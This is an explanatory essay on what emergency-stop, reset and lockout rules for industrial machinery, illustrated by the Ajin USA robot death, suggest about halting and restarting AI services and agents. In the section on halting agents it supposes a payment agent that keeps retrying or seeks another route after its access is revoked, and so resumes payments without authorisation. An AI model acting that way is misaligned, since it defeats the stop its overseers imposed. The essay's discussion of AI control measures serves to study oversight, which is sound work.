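# Restarting AI after an emergency halt: what the machinery rule on reset and restart can teach

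## Stopping, resetting and restarting: the question for AI

On a typical factory machine, the emergency stop is a red button that stays in once someone pushes it. When the trouble is over, a worker pulls the button out, but the machine stands still until someone else presses start at the control panel. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard on emergency stops, *Safety of machinery* (2015), forbids a design in which releasing the button starts the machine.

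The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence. Companies and governments have begun to halt AI systems in emergencies, and a system that many people depend on usually has to be restarted at some point. Industries that run dangerous machinery have had decades to work out how to do that, while AI developers have had much less time and have fewer rules to follow.

### The four steps

Stopping a machine in an emergency and starting it again involves four separate steps. The first is the emergency stop, which a single human action triggers. It halts the machine to avert or reduce a hazard, and it overrides the machine's other functions. The second is the held stop. The button latches, so the machine stays stopped until a person deliberately releases it, even if the original stop signal has gone. Until then, start commands have no effect. The third is the reset, which is that deliberate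 release. It ends the held stop and allows the machine to be started, but doesn't start it. The fourth is a separate start command, which sets the machine running.

Two people share the work in the factory scene, but the standard allows one operator to perform both required acts. Industries differ on whether a second person should take part.

A machine can start moving again during a held stop without anyone giving a start command. Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, retells one such case. On the evening of 5 July 2013, a railway engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also relied on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure.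 Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the breakers in the cab, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed forty-seven people. Canadian and American regulators responded with orders about how crews must secure a train once it has stopped.

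### Why the restart is dangerous

Someone who presses an emergency stop does not need to know much. Under ISO's emergency-stop standard, designers should make it possible for a person to decide to press the button without first considering the consequences. Restarting is a different kind of decision, because it returns power to a machine that someone recently had reason to stop.

Workers reach or climb into stopped machines to find and fix faults, so a stop tends to bring people into the places where movement would hurt them. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2000), an older standard on unexpected start-up, treats keeping a machine stopped while people are in its danger zones as one of the most important conditions of safe use. It mentions "a significant number of accidents" in which machines started unexpectedly after a stop for diagnosis or correction. It gives no figures, so it establishes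 that the danger is real but gives little idea of how common it is. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2017), also aims to let people work safely in danger zones.

Automation made the problem worse. A machine used to count as stopped when its parts were at rest, but an automated machine can be motionless and still in operation, for instance while its program waits for a sensor to register the next workpiece. A person looking at it cannot tell whether it has stopped. The 2000 edition lists several ways a machine can start unintentionally: a fault in the control system, a mistaken touch on a start control or a sensor, the return of power after a cut, or an outside force such as gravity, which moved the train at Lac-Mégantic.

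The original cause may also still be there. The button stopped the machine but did not fix a worn part or a wrong setting, and a machine that ran into trouble under certain conditions will probably do so again under the same conditions.

On a long production line, the person at the controls may be unable to see a colleague kneeling further along it. Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, a page of advice from a maker of safety controls, tells plants to release an emergency stop only after safely removing the hazard. Where nobody can check the whole area from the button, it suggests additional reset devices. Keeping the reset separate from the start gives someone time to go and check, but it doesn't ensure that anyone does.

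### What it means to halt an AI service or an AI agent

The AI systems discussed here are built around a model, a program trained on very large amounts of data to produce output, such as text or computer code, in response to a request. People use models in two main forms. An AI service is a model that a company offers to many users at once, through an app or a programming interface, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to choose and carry out actions with software tools over many steps. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe agents as systems that plan and act autonomously to accomplish complex goals, and attribute four capabilities to them: perception, planning, memory and execution. Their report, on managing the risks of agents, accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research.

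A chatbot can draft an email, but the user sends it. In an agent, the model outputs a request to send the email, and the program around the model, which holds the account password, sends it. Perez stresses this division between model and program because it shows where a halt can work. The program is conventional software, so an operator can stop it by conventional means, such as cancelling the password, whatever the model outputs.

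Halting a service means stopping some or all of its users from getting answers. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July 2026, and it had not become law by October. The bill would require large providers to be able to stop inference (the running of a trained model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. It would also require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider milder measures, including slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to an earlier version. The choice of measure affects the restart, because restoring one suspended account is a much smaller decision than reopening a model to everyone.

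Agents are harder to halt, since their parts usually run on different firms' computers and a halt in one place can leave the rest running. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The firm that runs the model can stop it from producing further output, but payment instructions it has already issued may still go through. The company can revoke the agent's access to the bank account, but the agent's program may then retry or look for another route. Shutting down the server ends the program, though another copy can start elsewhere, and the model keeps answering its other users. Cutting the electricity stops everything running on that equipment and may also destroy the logs showing which invoices the agent had paid. Perez counts six places where an operator or an authority could halt a running agent, from the model down to the power supply, and finds that none of these halts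 undoes what the agent has already done outside its own computers.

An agent's pending actions are those it has queued or sent but whose effects are not yet complete when it halts. They create much of the risk in restarting it. If the company switches its payment agent back on without knowing which payments went through, the agent may pay some suppliers twice. Bengio and colleagues accordingly ask that operators be able to pause an agent, redirect it and reverse its actions as well as stop it, with responses that range from slowing it down, through isolating it, to ending it altogether. They assign the job of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in.

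The four steps exist in software too, but they stay separate only if somebody designs the system that way. While its bank permission is revoked, the agent cannot pay anyone, which amounts to a held stop. Giving the permission back is a reset. But if the program has kept retrying, its next attempt succeeds, and payments resume without a start command from anyone. Services have a similar weakness. Customers' own software sends many of the requests automatically, so the model may be working for thousands of users again within moments of the provider reopening access. The rule about the red button does not allow a factory machine to restart this way.

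### What must be true, and who decides

Any restart requires deciding what must be true before operation resumes and who may authorise it. Authorisation to resume is a decision by a named person or body that operation may begin again. It differs from the start command, which carries out that decision. For example, a regulator may authorise the restart while an operator presses the button. In a small workshop one person does both, so the difference is easy to miss.

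A restart rule needs both to set conditions and to name someone who must confirm they are met. Without that confirmation, pressure to resume operation will tend to override the conditions, and a person given no conditions has nothing definite to check. AI rules have mostly addressed stopping and neglected restarting. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence.

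Current practice with agents includes something close to a restart rule, but for much smaller interruptions. Bengio and colleagues find that OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and LangChain, which makes software for building agents, have arrived at a common pattern. The agent pauses before a consequential action, presents information about it to a person, and resumes only after that person makes an explicit, recorded decision. But designers plan these pauses, and nothing has necessarily gone wrong when they occur, so it is not obvious that the practice carries over to an emergency.

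The same report also describes warnings from two AI companies, Perplexity and Anthropic, about approval fatigue, in which people who see many confirmation prompts get used to them and begin to approve without scrutiny. Their approvals are still recorded but no longer work as a check. A rule that requires a person to authorise restarting AI after an emergency could fail in the same way if that person gives authorisation often or in a hurry.

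### Resuming unchanged and returning after repair

What must be true before a restart depends a good deal on whether the system comes back unchanged or altered. Suppose someone presses the stop button on an escalator as a prank, and staff check that nobody has fallen and start it again. This is an example of resuming unchanged. The escalator needs no alteration, and staff only have to establish that the alarm was false, or that the cause lay outside the machine and has gone.

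The Boeing 737 MAX had to be repaired before it could return to service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model on 13 March 2019, after the crashes of a Lion Air and an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft but before anyone had determined the cause. Perez describes the problem as a design flaw that the certification process had let through, in which an automated flight-control system interacted badly with a sensor and with the pilots. Returning the aircraft to service unchanged would have brought back the same danger. The FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, once it had specified the corrective work that each aircraft needed before it flew again. The return also required new software, new training and recertification.

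The FAA had handled Boeing's 787 in much the same way in 2013, after two battery incidents. Airlines could resume flights once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. In both cases, the agency set no return date in advance and required proof that the risk was gone. That requirement is demanding, but the standard is also lenient because it allows aircraft to return before investigators have finished explaining what happened.

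It can be hard to tell which kind of restart an AI agent is getting. Agents keep information between sessions and take in outside material, so an agent may change even if nobody alters it. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent in operation may no longer behave as it did when it was approved. An operator who restarts it with its memory intact may believe it is resuming unchanged, when the problem is in that memory. The remedy Bengio and colleagues propose includes monitoring that does not rely on the agent's own account of itself, and checkpoints, which are saved records of an agent's earlier state. An operator can return the agent to a checkpoint, but this helps only if someone can tell which one predates the problem.

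When a developer repairs a model by retraining it, the tests that the old version passed are weaker evidence about the new one. Bengio and colleagues want developers to signal such material changes so that others can verify the model again. A repair can also leave the model unchanged. The company with the payment agent might bring back the same model and program, but with a spending limit and no power to add new payees. It would then need evidence about the limits, in particular whether the agent can get around them.

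## The machinery rule: resetting an emergency stop must not start the machine

*Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) sets safety requirements for machines sold in the European Union. Under it, disengaging an emergency stop "must not restart the machinery but only permit restarting". Other sections of the Directive cover how a machine must be started, and technical standards specify how switches and circuits should meet both requirements.

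### The legal text

Section 1.2.3 of the Directive's Annex I allows a machine to start only through "voluntary actuation" of a control provided for that purpose, so a person has to operate it deliberately. The same rule applies to restarting after a stoppage, "whatever the cause", so it covers emergencies as well as jams and routine breaks. It also applies to a significant change in operating conditions, such as a large increase in speed.

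The section then allows two exceptions, as long as neither leads to a hazardous situation. A person may restart the machine with a different control, and a machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention. For example, a bottling line that pauses because the next machine is full can resume by itself once there is room.

Under section 1.2.4.3, an emergency stop command must last until someone specifically overrides it. The button must not be able to latch without sending the command, because a worker who saw it pushed in might trust a machine that was still live. Releasing the button must take "an appropriate operation". This section has no exception for automatic mode. The natural reading of the two sections together is that the bottling line may resume by itself after an ordinary pause, but not because someone has released an emergency stop.

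Section 1.2.2 also requires that the operator be able to make sure, from each control position, that nobody is in the danger zones, or that the control system prevent a start while somebody is. Where neither is possible, the machine must give a warning by sound or light, and people must have time to get out or prevent the start. None of these sections requires finding out why someone pressed the button before the machine is restarted.

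On 20 January 2027 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Directive, which governs new machines until then. Machines already on the market by that date may stay on sale. The consolidated text of 29 May 2026 puts the requirements in Annex III under the same section numbers, and its wording on starting and on emergency stops is almost identical, with "shall" in place of "must". But section 1.2.6 now covers more. The Directive required that a machine not start unexpectedly when its power fails, fluctuates or returns, and the Regulation extends this to the machine's connection to a communication network. A machine must not start because a lost connection has come back, for instance by acting on a start command that had been waiting in a queue.

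The Regulation covers some AI, and it sets requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", whose software changes as it learns. Such a machine may not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the machinery text. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now be part of machinery law instead of applying through the EU AI Act. The European Commission has to add them to Annex III, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendments, reproduced in the online guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, change Articles 8, 20 and 47 but not the emergency-stop section.

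The Regulation's main definition of machinery requires at least one moving part, and the Regulation excludes most information technology equipment. The rule therefore covers a robot arm with a learned vision system but not a chatbot running on a server.

### Three editions of the emergency-stop standard

ISO 13850, the ISO standard on emergency stops, gives the design details. Manufacturers do not have to follow it. But according to an annex in the European edition, ISO (2015), a machine that complies with the standard is presumed to conform to section 1.2.4.3 of the Directive once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. An inspector who disagrees then has to show where the machine falls short.

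The first edition of the ISO standard, from 1996, required that no start command, "intended, unintended or unexpected", take effect until someone had reset the emergency stop. Under this edition, the button already had to latch when pressed, and releasing it could not restart the machine. It could be released only by hand, at the button itself. If workers had pressed several buttons, they had to release all of them before the machine could start. On a large machine, two people may press different buttons for different reasons, and this requirement keeps either of them from cancelling the other's stop by releasing their own button.

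The 1996 edition also covered the ropes workers pull to stop some machines, which run alongside the machinery. It said the reset should be placed where a person can see the whole rope. Where that was impracticable, the instructions should tell staff to inspect the machinery along the entire rope and look for the reason someone had pulled it.

In the foreword to the second edition, in 2006, ISO listed two significant changes: the stop command had to be reset manually, and emergency stop devices had to latch mechanically. The 1996 text already called for a latching button that a person released by hand, so the new edition seems mostly to have made the requirements more precise. It extended the manual requirement from the button to the whole stop command, so a control system could not clear the command by itself. According to a catalogue summary of the 2006 edition, ISO also allowed a reset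 only at the place where someone had triggered the stop, which brings the person back to where the trouble probably was.

The 2015 edition is current, and ISO began a periodic review of it in October 2025. This edition still requires an intentional reset at the button, and turns the old advice about ropes into a requirement for every machine. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a maker of industrial switches, quotes the clause, which says the manufacturer's instructions must tell people to inspect the machinery before releasing the button, in order to "detect the reason for actuation".

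That is the closest the machinery rule comes to addressing the cause, and it is a weak requirement. It binds whoever writes the manual. The machine cannot detect whether anyone has inspected it, and the sentence calls for a search but doesn't require anyone to find the cause before the machine runs again.

Under the 2015 edition, each button normally stops the whole machine, but in a large installation designers may limit a button to one section if stopping everything would create new hazards or needlessly interrupt production. Workers must be able to tell from the button which section it stops. This also matters for a restart, because a person who releases a button needs to know how much machinery they are making ready to move.

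### Six conditions for a manual reset

Many stops come from a safeguard rather than a red button, and these are called protective stops. A light curtain, for example, shines beams of light across an opening and stops the machine when a hand or body interrupts them. A separate standard, ISO 13849-1, applies to the parts of a control system that perform safety functions. Its third edition, ISO (2015), covers manual reset in clause 5.2.2, and ISO issued a fourth edition in April 2023.

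*5.2.2 Manual reset function*, a post on the control engineering forum PLCtalk, quotes the clause. After a safeguard stops the machine, the stop must last until conditions are safe for restarting. If the risk assessment requires it, a person must then confirm the end of the stop by a manual, separate and deliberate action. The clause sets six conditions for how that action works. A forum post is a weak source for a standard, but the PLCnext documentation, which covers a line of industrial controllers, lists five of the six. The other condition, that a reset prepares the machine to accept a separate start command, agrees with the EU's text.

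The reset needs a separate, manually operated device within the safety-related part of the system. If closing a gate counted as the reset, a gate that swung shut behind a worker could clear the stop while the worker was inside. Keeping the reset within the safety-related part also prevents a fault in the ordinary control computer from causing a false reset.

The reset works only if all safety functions and safeguards are working. This prevents a restart with a gate open, a sensor dead or another emergency stop still pressed. If the worker presses reset and nothing happens, they have to find out why.

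**The reset itself must not move the machine.** Someone who has just cleared a jam may press reset to see whether the fault light goes out, while a colleague still has a hand in the machine. If the reset also started the machine, it could injure the colleague.

Resetting an emergency stop should take a deliberate action. A sleeve, a dropped tool or a person leaning on the panel should not be able to trigger the reset. Designers can recess the reset button or put a collar around it.

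Resetting the emergency stop only makes the machine ready for a separate start command, which must come after the reset. Otherwise, an earlier start command that somebody gave impatiently or a program stored could take effect as soon as the stop ended.

**Acceptance on release.** The controller accepts the reset when the person releases the button, not when they press it. Releasing the button switches its electrical signal from on to off, a change engineers call the falling edge. If the controller instead reacted whenever the signal was on, a jammed button, a taped-down button or a short circuit feeding a permanent signal into the input would act as a standing reset. Every later stop would then end as soon as the safeguard cleared, without anyone touching anything. A jammed button produces no falling edge, so the machine stays stopped. However, a loose wire that makes and breaks contact can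 look like a press and a release.

The position of the reset button matters as much as its signal. A manual from the sensor maker SICK, hosted on ManualsHive, repeats the requirement to detect the falling edge and places the button outside the hazardous area, with a complete view of it. Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* also advises keeping the button outside. This placement prevents anyone in danger from reaching the button and lets the person resetting the machine see whether anyone is still in the area.

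Large robot cells have corners that nobody can see from outside. In a 2025 draft standard on people who may remain undetected in such spaces, ISO lists remedies that include sensors that detect people, obstacles that leave no room to stand, and a reset sequence with a time limit. In a typical sequence, a worker looks around inside the cell, presses a button there, then walks out and presses a second one before the time runs out.

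### A press with two emergency stop buttons

A hydraulic press shows how these requirements fit together. Pressurized fluid drives a ram down onto a sheet of metal. Button A is on the operator's panel and button B is at the back. A safety controller, a small computer dedicated to the safety devices, controls whether fluid can reach the ram. The panel also has a reset button and a start button.

Each emergency stop has an electrical circuit that is closed while the button is out and open while it is pushed in. A broken wire also opens the circuit, so it stops the press just as the button would.

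IEC 60204-1, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers the electrical details of such a machine. According to *Manual start*, a glossary entry from the safety technology supplier Dold, the standard prescribes a reset button for emergency stops. Despite the entry's title, the button produces only an enable signal, which corresponds to the permission in this example. The times below are illustrative.

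| Time (min:s) | What people do | Circuit A | Circuit B | Permission | Ram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The press is running | closed | closed | on | moving |
| 0:10 | The operator presses A | open | closed | off | stops |
| 0:12 | A colleague at the back presses B | open | open | off | still |
| 1:00 | Someone presses start | open | open | off | still |
| 9:00 | After an inspection, the operator pulls A out | closed | open | off | still |
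| 9:05 | The operator presses and releases reset | closed | open | off | still |
| 12:00 | The colleague pulls B out | closed | closed | off | still |
| 12:10 | The operator presses reset and holds it | closed | closed | off | still |
| 12:11 | The operator lets go of reset | closed | closed | on | still |
| 12:20 | The operator presses start | closed | closed | on | moving |

The reset at 9:05 fails because the colleague's emergency stop button is still pushed in. The colleague may be under the ram or may have seen something the operator has not. Under ISO 13850, releasing the buttons is the reset. This press also requires a push of the reset button, so the stop lasts until 12:11. For the next nine seconds the press is ready but motionless, and anyone who notices a problem can still push an emergency stop button before the ram moves.

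Now suppose that someone has kept the start button wedged down since 1:00, so its signal is still on when permission returns at 12:11. In a simple circuit that starts the press whenever permission and the start signal are both on, the ram would move at the moment of the reset. That would break the rule that a reset must not start the machine, but not the 1996 rule that no start command can take effect before the reset, because the command is still there afterwards. To comply, the designer makes the controller respond only when the start signal changes from off to on after permission has returned. The wedged button then does nothing until someone frees it and presses it again.

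A power failure is harder, because it can erase whatever the controller had stored. The return of power is one of the causes of unexpected start-up that ISO lists in ISO 14118, its standard on that danger. What happens to the press depends on when the power goes:

- **While the press is running.** When the electricity returns, both circuits are closed, since nobody has pressed anything. If the controller gave permission at once and the program still held its last command, the ram would resume its stroke. A restart inhibit prevents this: the controller always wakes with permission off, and the operator has to press reset and then start.
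- **While button A is in.** The latch is mechanical, so the button stays in without electricity and the circuit is still open when the power returns. An electronic record of the stop might have vanished.
- **Between 12:00 and 12:11, when both buttons are out but the reset is not yet complete.** No latch holds the stop any longer, and only the controller's memory shows that a reset is still due. The restart inhibit covers this case as well.
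- **Between 12:11 and 12:20.** Permission disappears with the power, and the operator has to press reset again.

The European Union's Regulation requires that the machine not start unexpectedly when power is interrupted or comes back, but a manufacturer may achieve that with a design other than this one. The Regulation also requires that no moving part fall when the supply fails. A raised ram can sink under its own weight even when every start signal is off, so the press needs a valve or a mechanical support that holds without power. The train at Lac-Mégantic rolled away in much the same way once its air pressure had gone.

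### Protective stops that reset themselves

Emergency stops always need a manual reset, but the clause in ISO 13849-1 requires one after a protective stop only if the risk assessment indicates it. On a light curtain, manual reset can be a setting, as Omron's glossary entry *manual reset* describes. With the setting on, the machine stays stopped after the beams clear until someone applies the reset. With automatic reset, the curtain's outputs come back on as soon as the beams are clear, and whether the machine then moves depends on the rest of the control system.

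Automatic reset makes sense at a packing station where a worker reaches in hundreds of times in a shift. A reset button there would slow the work, and the worker would soon press it without looking, another case of approval fatigue. If the light curtain is so close to the moving parts that nobody can fit between them, clear beams mean that the worker has withdrawn their hands. If a person can walk through the curtain, the beams also clear when that person is standing inside, and an automatic reset could restart the machine around them. The European Union's Regulation requires that moving parts be unable to start while they are within the operator's reach, so automatic reset is acceptable only in the first arrangement.

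It makes sense to treat an emergency stop differently from a light curtain because no sensor on the machine can detect when the reason for pressing it has gone. A light curtain responds to one condition and can measure when that condition has ended. Someone who presses an emergency stop may have seen smoke, heard a scream or misread a gauge, so a person has to check whether the reason still applies.

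### Who may press reset

The texts require the act to be voluntary, intentional, manual and separate, but they specify much less about who may perform it. The European Union's Regulation defines an operator as anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, so a cleaner counts as an operator. The emergency-stop section does not mention the operator. It sets no requirements for rank, training or independence from the person who wants production to resume, so the person who pressed the button may release it a second later.

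The Regulation's section on operating modes allows a manufacturer to restrict certain functions to certain categories of operator, but the Regulation has no such provision for the reset. One possible explanation is that the Regulation is product law, which binds manufacturers, and a manufacturer cannot know who will be on shift in a customer's factory. Member states remain free to make their own rules for protecting the workers who use machines. An employer can also restrict who may restart a machine, but the emergency stop button will still work for anybody.

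Manufacturers have sold emergency stop buttons that need a key to reset, which would let the employer choose who can reset them. The 2015 edition of ISO 13850 advises against these buttons. IDEC explains that this is because someone may leave the key in the button and the next person to hit it in an emergency could injure their hand, not because of concerns about who should have the authority to reset it. IDEC also points out that the standard requires protection against pressing the button by accident but not against resetting it by accident. When several people are inside a machine during maintenance, any of them, or a passer-by, could reset the button by pulling it out.

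In a note to the 2015 edition, ISO therefore warns that an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. People who work inside a machine need stronger protection, such as lockout, in which they cut off the machine's energy and lock the switch. IDEC sells a partial substitute, an emergency stop button that takes padlocks. Once the button is pressed, each worker adds a personal lock and keeps the key, and nobody can release the button until every lock is off. The people whom a restart could injure then control the reset, whatever their rank, but the standard does not require factories to buy such a button.

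## Lockout and the 2016 robot death at Ajin USA

In the United States, employers must provide locks for workers who service dangerous machines. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) introduced this requirement in *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989). In 2016, a robot killed a worker at a car parts plant in Alabama. According to OSHA, the employer had never given the workers locks.

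### The restart

Ajin USA makes metal parts for Hyundai and Kia vehicles in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, operated machines there. On 18 June 2016 her assembly line stopped, and a computer showed a "Stud Fault" on Robot 23, which mounted mirror pillars onto dashboard frames. Bolts often stuck in that robot. Elsea's team called maintenance, but nobody came. After several minutes she picked up a tool and entered the robot's cell, the screened-off area around it, to clear the fault herself. The robot started up and crushed her against a dashboard frame.

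A colleague then hit the emergency stop, but Elsea was still trapped, and nobody there knew how to make the robot release her. Rescue workers arrived several minutes later and locked the robot's power switch so that it could not start again. Elsea died the next day. Much of this detail comes from *Inside Alabama's Auto Jobs Boom*, a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation that Portside reprinted. It describes a video that OSHA obtained.

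In the government's accounts, more people were in danger. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016), three co-workers entered the cell with Elsea. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* also reports that several people were inside when the robot moved, and that none of them had followed the procedure for cutting off its power.

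Ajin had written such a procedure. But in the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells without following it at least five times in front of their supervisors, who did nothing. On two other occasions, the supervisors themselves went in without following it. According to the Justice Department, supervisors failed to enforce the procedure effectively for at least two years, and Ajin knew it. Workers were also under pressure to keep the line moving. A co-worker told Businessweek that Elsea's team had a quota of 420 dashboard frames per shift and seldom made more than 350.

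### The guilty plea and the unfinished penalty case

Ajin pleaded guilty to willfully violating the lockout standard. On 9 November 2020, the court ordered the company to pay a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate, according to OSHA's *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies* (2020). The court also placed Ajin on probation for three years, with weekly inspections and an outside auditor.

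The Labor Department's separate case over civil penalties has taken much longer. In December 2016 the Department proposed $2,565,621 in penalties against Ajin and two staffing agencies. It accused Ajin of failing to use its energy-control procedures, provide safety locks and guard its machines properly. An administrative law judge upheld most of the violations in February 2023. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023) put the penalties at more than $1.3 million, but Business Insurance's *Auto parts maker must pay more than $1M in worker's death* (2023) reported $1,072,498.

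Neither figure is final. In March 2023 the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent body that hears disputes over OSHA citations, agreed to review the judge's ruling. In its *Briefing Notice*, the Commission asks, among other things, whether the judge should have relied on the plea agreement in finding some of the violations willful. The case was still on the *Commissioners' Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on June 30, 2026* (2026), and the Commission had announced no decision by 5 November (Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, 2026).

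### How lockout works

Lawyers cite the lockout standard as 29 CFR 1910.147, its place in the Code of Federal Regulations. The text, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), covers servicing and maintenance in which an unexpected start or a release of stored energy could hurt someone. It counts unjamming a machine as servicing. For a robot cell, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

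1. The worker finds out what kinds of energy the robot uses, how dangerous they are and how to control them. A robot may run on compressed air as well as electricity.
2. Someone shuts the robot down in the normal way.
3. The worker isolates it by operating every switch or valve that physically cuts off its energy.
4. The worker puts a lock on each of those devices to hold it in the off position. The lock identifies its owner and is strong enough that removing it without the key takes something like bolt cutters.
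5. The worker deals with any stored energy, for instance by letting out compressed air or propping up a raised arm.
6. The worker verifies that the energy is gone. A common method is to press the start button and see that nothing moves.
7. The work begins. If the worker needs power for a test, everyone leaves the cell and the locks come off. After the test, the worker isolates and locks the robot again before going back in.
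8. When the work is done, the worker checks that nobody has left tools behind, that the robot's parts are intact, and that everyone is out or in a safe position.
9. The worker removes the locks. The people who operate the robot or work nearby must hear that the locks are off before anyone starts it.

If a switch can't take a lock, OSHA allows a warning tag instead, with words such as "Do Not Operate". An employer may also use tags on a switch that takes a lock, but must show that they protect people just as well. The standard requires employers to teach workers that a tag does not physically hold the switch in place and may give them a false sense of security.

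The lockout rule exempts minor servicing during normal production if the task is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if the employer provides other effective protection. Clearing a bolt that often sticks seems to meet the first condition, but Elsea's team did not have effective protection, since they were standing beside a robot that could still move.

### Who may remove a lock

Only the worker who applied a lock may remove it, and the machine cannot run while the lock is on. Each worker with a lock can therefore block the restart without giving a reason or outranking anyone. A plant manager who wants the line running again has to wait for a temporary worker to come out and unlock the switch.

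If a worker goes home with the key to their lock, the employer may have the lock removed, but only under a written procedure for which it has trained its staff. The employer must verify that the worker is not at the facility, make all reasonable efforts to tell them that their lock is gone, and make sure they know before they start work there again. It does not need the worker's consent. That makes sense if the veto is meant to protect the worker's body, because a worker who has left the site is no longer in the robot's way. If the worker is still in the building and refuses to remove the lock, this exception does not allow the employer to cut it off.

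When several people work on a large machine, locking every switch individually can take many locks. If the machine has a dozen switches, a crew of ten would need 120. Crews can use a lockbox instead. One person locks all the switches and puts the keys in the box, and each crew member then puts a personal lock on the box. Nobody can reach the keys until every personal lock is off. OSHA requires one authorised employee to take primary responsibility for the group and to be able to find out which members are still exposed. If several crews are involved, someone must coordinate them all. But each worker applies a personal lock when starting work and removes it when stopping, so the coordinator cannot decide for them that they are safe.

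The employer must have a procedure for shift changes that passes protection from the departing workers to the arriving ones without a gap. The simplest way is for each arriving worker to put a lock on before the departing worker takes theirs off.

Interactive Training Systems' *Safety Devices*, a plant training page for robot cells, applies the same idea to the gate. Each person who enters puts a lock through the handle of the open gate so that it can't latch shut. Under its instructions, workers also lock out the energy sources before doing any work inside.

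Under the standard, only the authorised employees who are doing the servicing may apply locks, so fewer people can veto a restart than the standard's purpose might suggest. Someone who operates the machine or works beside it is an "affected employee", who is notified of the lockout but may not apply a lock. An operator becomes an authorised employee when their duties include servicing, and the employer must then train them for it. Elsea was doing servicing work, but according to OSHA she had neither the training nor a lock.

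Lockout also only partly settles who may authorise a restart. It lets certain people refuse, but once the last lock is off, the standard lets the employer decide who starts the machine and when. The standard also doesn't require anyone to establish why the machine failed. The checks before release cover people, tools and the condition of the parts, so a robot that is likely to jam again in ten minutes can go back into service.

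### Would a separate start command have saved Elsea?

European machinery law did not apply in Alabama, and its rule on emergency stops, as written, would not have helped. The rule covers what happens after an emergency stop is reset, but the line had stopped because of a fault, and nobody hit the emergency stop until the robot had already struck Elsea.

A broader version of the rule might have saved Elsea. The robot was probably motionless but still in operation, waiting for a signal that the fault had cleared. Businessweek links the restart to whatever Elsea did to the robot, though it does not identify the signal. If clearing the fault restarted the robot, a control system that required a reset and a separate start command after every fault would have kept it still. European law is narrower because it exempts machines in automatic mode unless the restart would be hazardous. The restart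 was plainly hazardous with people in the cell, but the control system would have needed some way to detect them.

If Elsea had instead pressed the emergency stop before going in, the button would have latched, and clearing the fault would not have moved the robot. She would probably have survived, as long as nobody else released the button. But anyone may release it, and her team was in a hurry. A colleague could have seen the fault clear, assumed that everyone was out, reset the stop and pressed start. The robot would still have hit her, even though the colleague had followed the rule by making the reset and the start separate, deliberate actions. The conditions for a manual reset, such as a clear view of the danger zone, make this mistake less likely. If Elsea had put her own lock on the power switch, the robot would not have moved, whichever buttons the colleague pressed.

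There are also physical reasons why a stop button cannot replace lockout. Under OSHA's standard, push buttons and other control-circuit devices do not count as energy-isolating devices. A button signals the control system to stop the machine, which stays still only while that system works properly, whereas an isolating switch cuts off the supply itself. A stop button also may not release stored energy, such as compressed air. And it cannot show how many people are inside, whereas four workers in a cell would leave four locks on the switch.

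But lockout works only if people use it. Ajin's procedure would have kept the robot still, but for years supervisors let workers ignore it. Following it takes time, and the workers who would have had to follow it were trying to meet the quota. An employer can take away workers' veto over a restart by not handing out locks or by making workers worse off for using them.

### The veto and AI

Lockout protects people who can get out of the way. A worker removes the lock after leaving the cell, so the worker is out of danger by the time the robot moves. Users of an AI service have no equivalent way to get clear before a restart, because the restart itself exposes them. If a chatbot has been giving dangerous medical advice, its users are safe from that advice while the service is down and at risk again when it comes back.

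Individual vetoes are also harder to use with large groups. Four people in a robot cell can each have a veto and delay the line by only a few minutes. If each of a million users had one, a single person could keep the service down indefinitely, including for people whom the outage is hurting. A majority vote would avoid that, but it would no longer work like a lock, since the people who lost the vote would still bear the risk.

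Many of the people an AI system can harm are not its users. A faulty payment agent might send a supplier's money to the wrong account, and an agent with access to medical files might publish a stranger's records. Nobody can give these people a lock in advance, because nobody knows who they will be.

A regulator, a safety officer or someone else could hold the veto for them. That person would resemble the coordinator in a group lockout, but the coordinator may be under pressure to get the machine running, and OSHA requires the workers' personal locks as well. The rule for absent workers is a closer fit because it lets the employer act for someone who is not present. But the employer must first verify that the person is out of danger, which an AI company cannot do for everyone its model might affect. The company could still meet the rule's other requirements by trying to reach the people it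 knows are affected and telling them about the restart before they use the service again.

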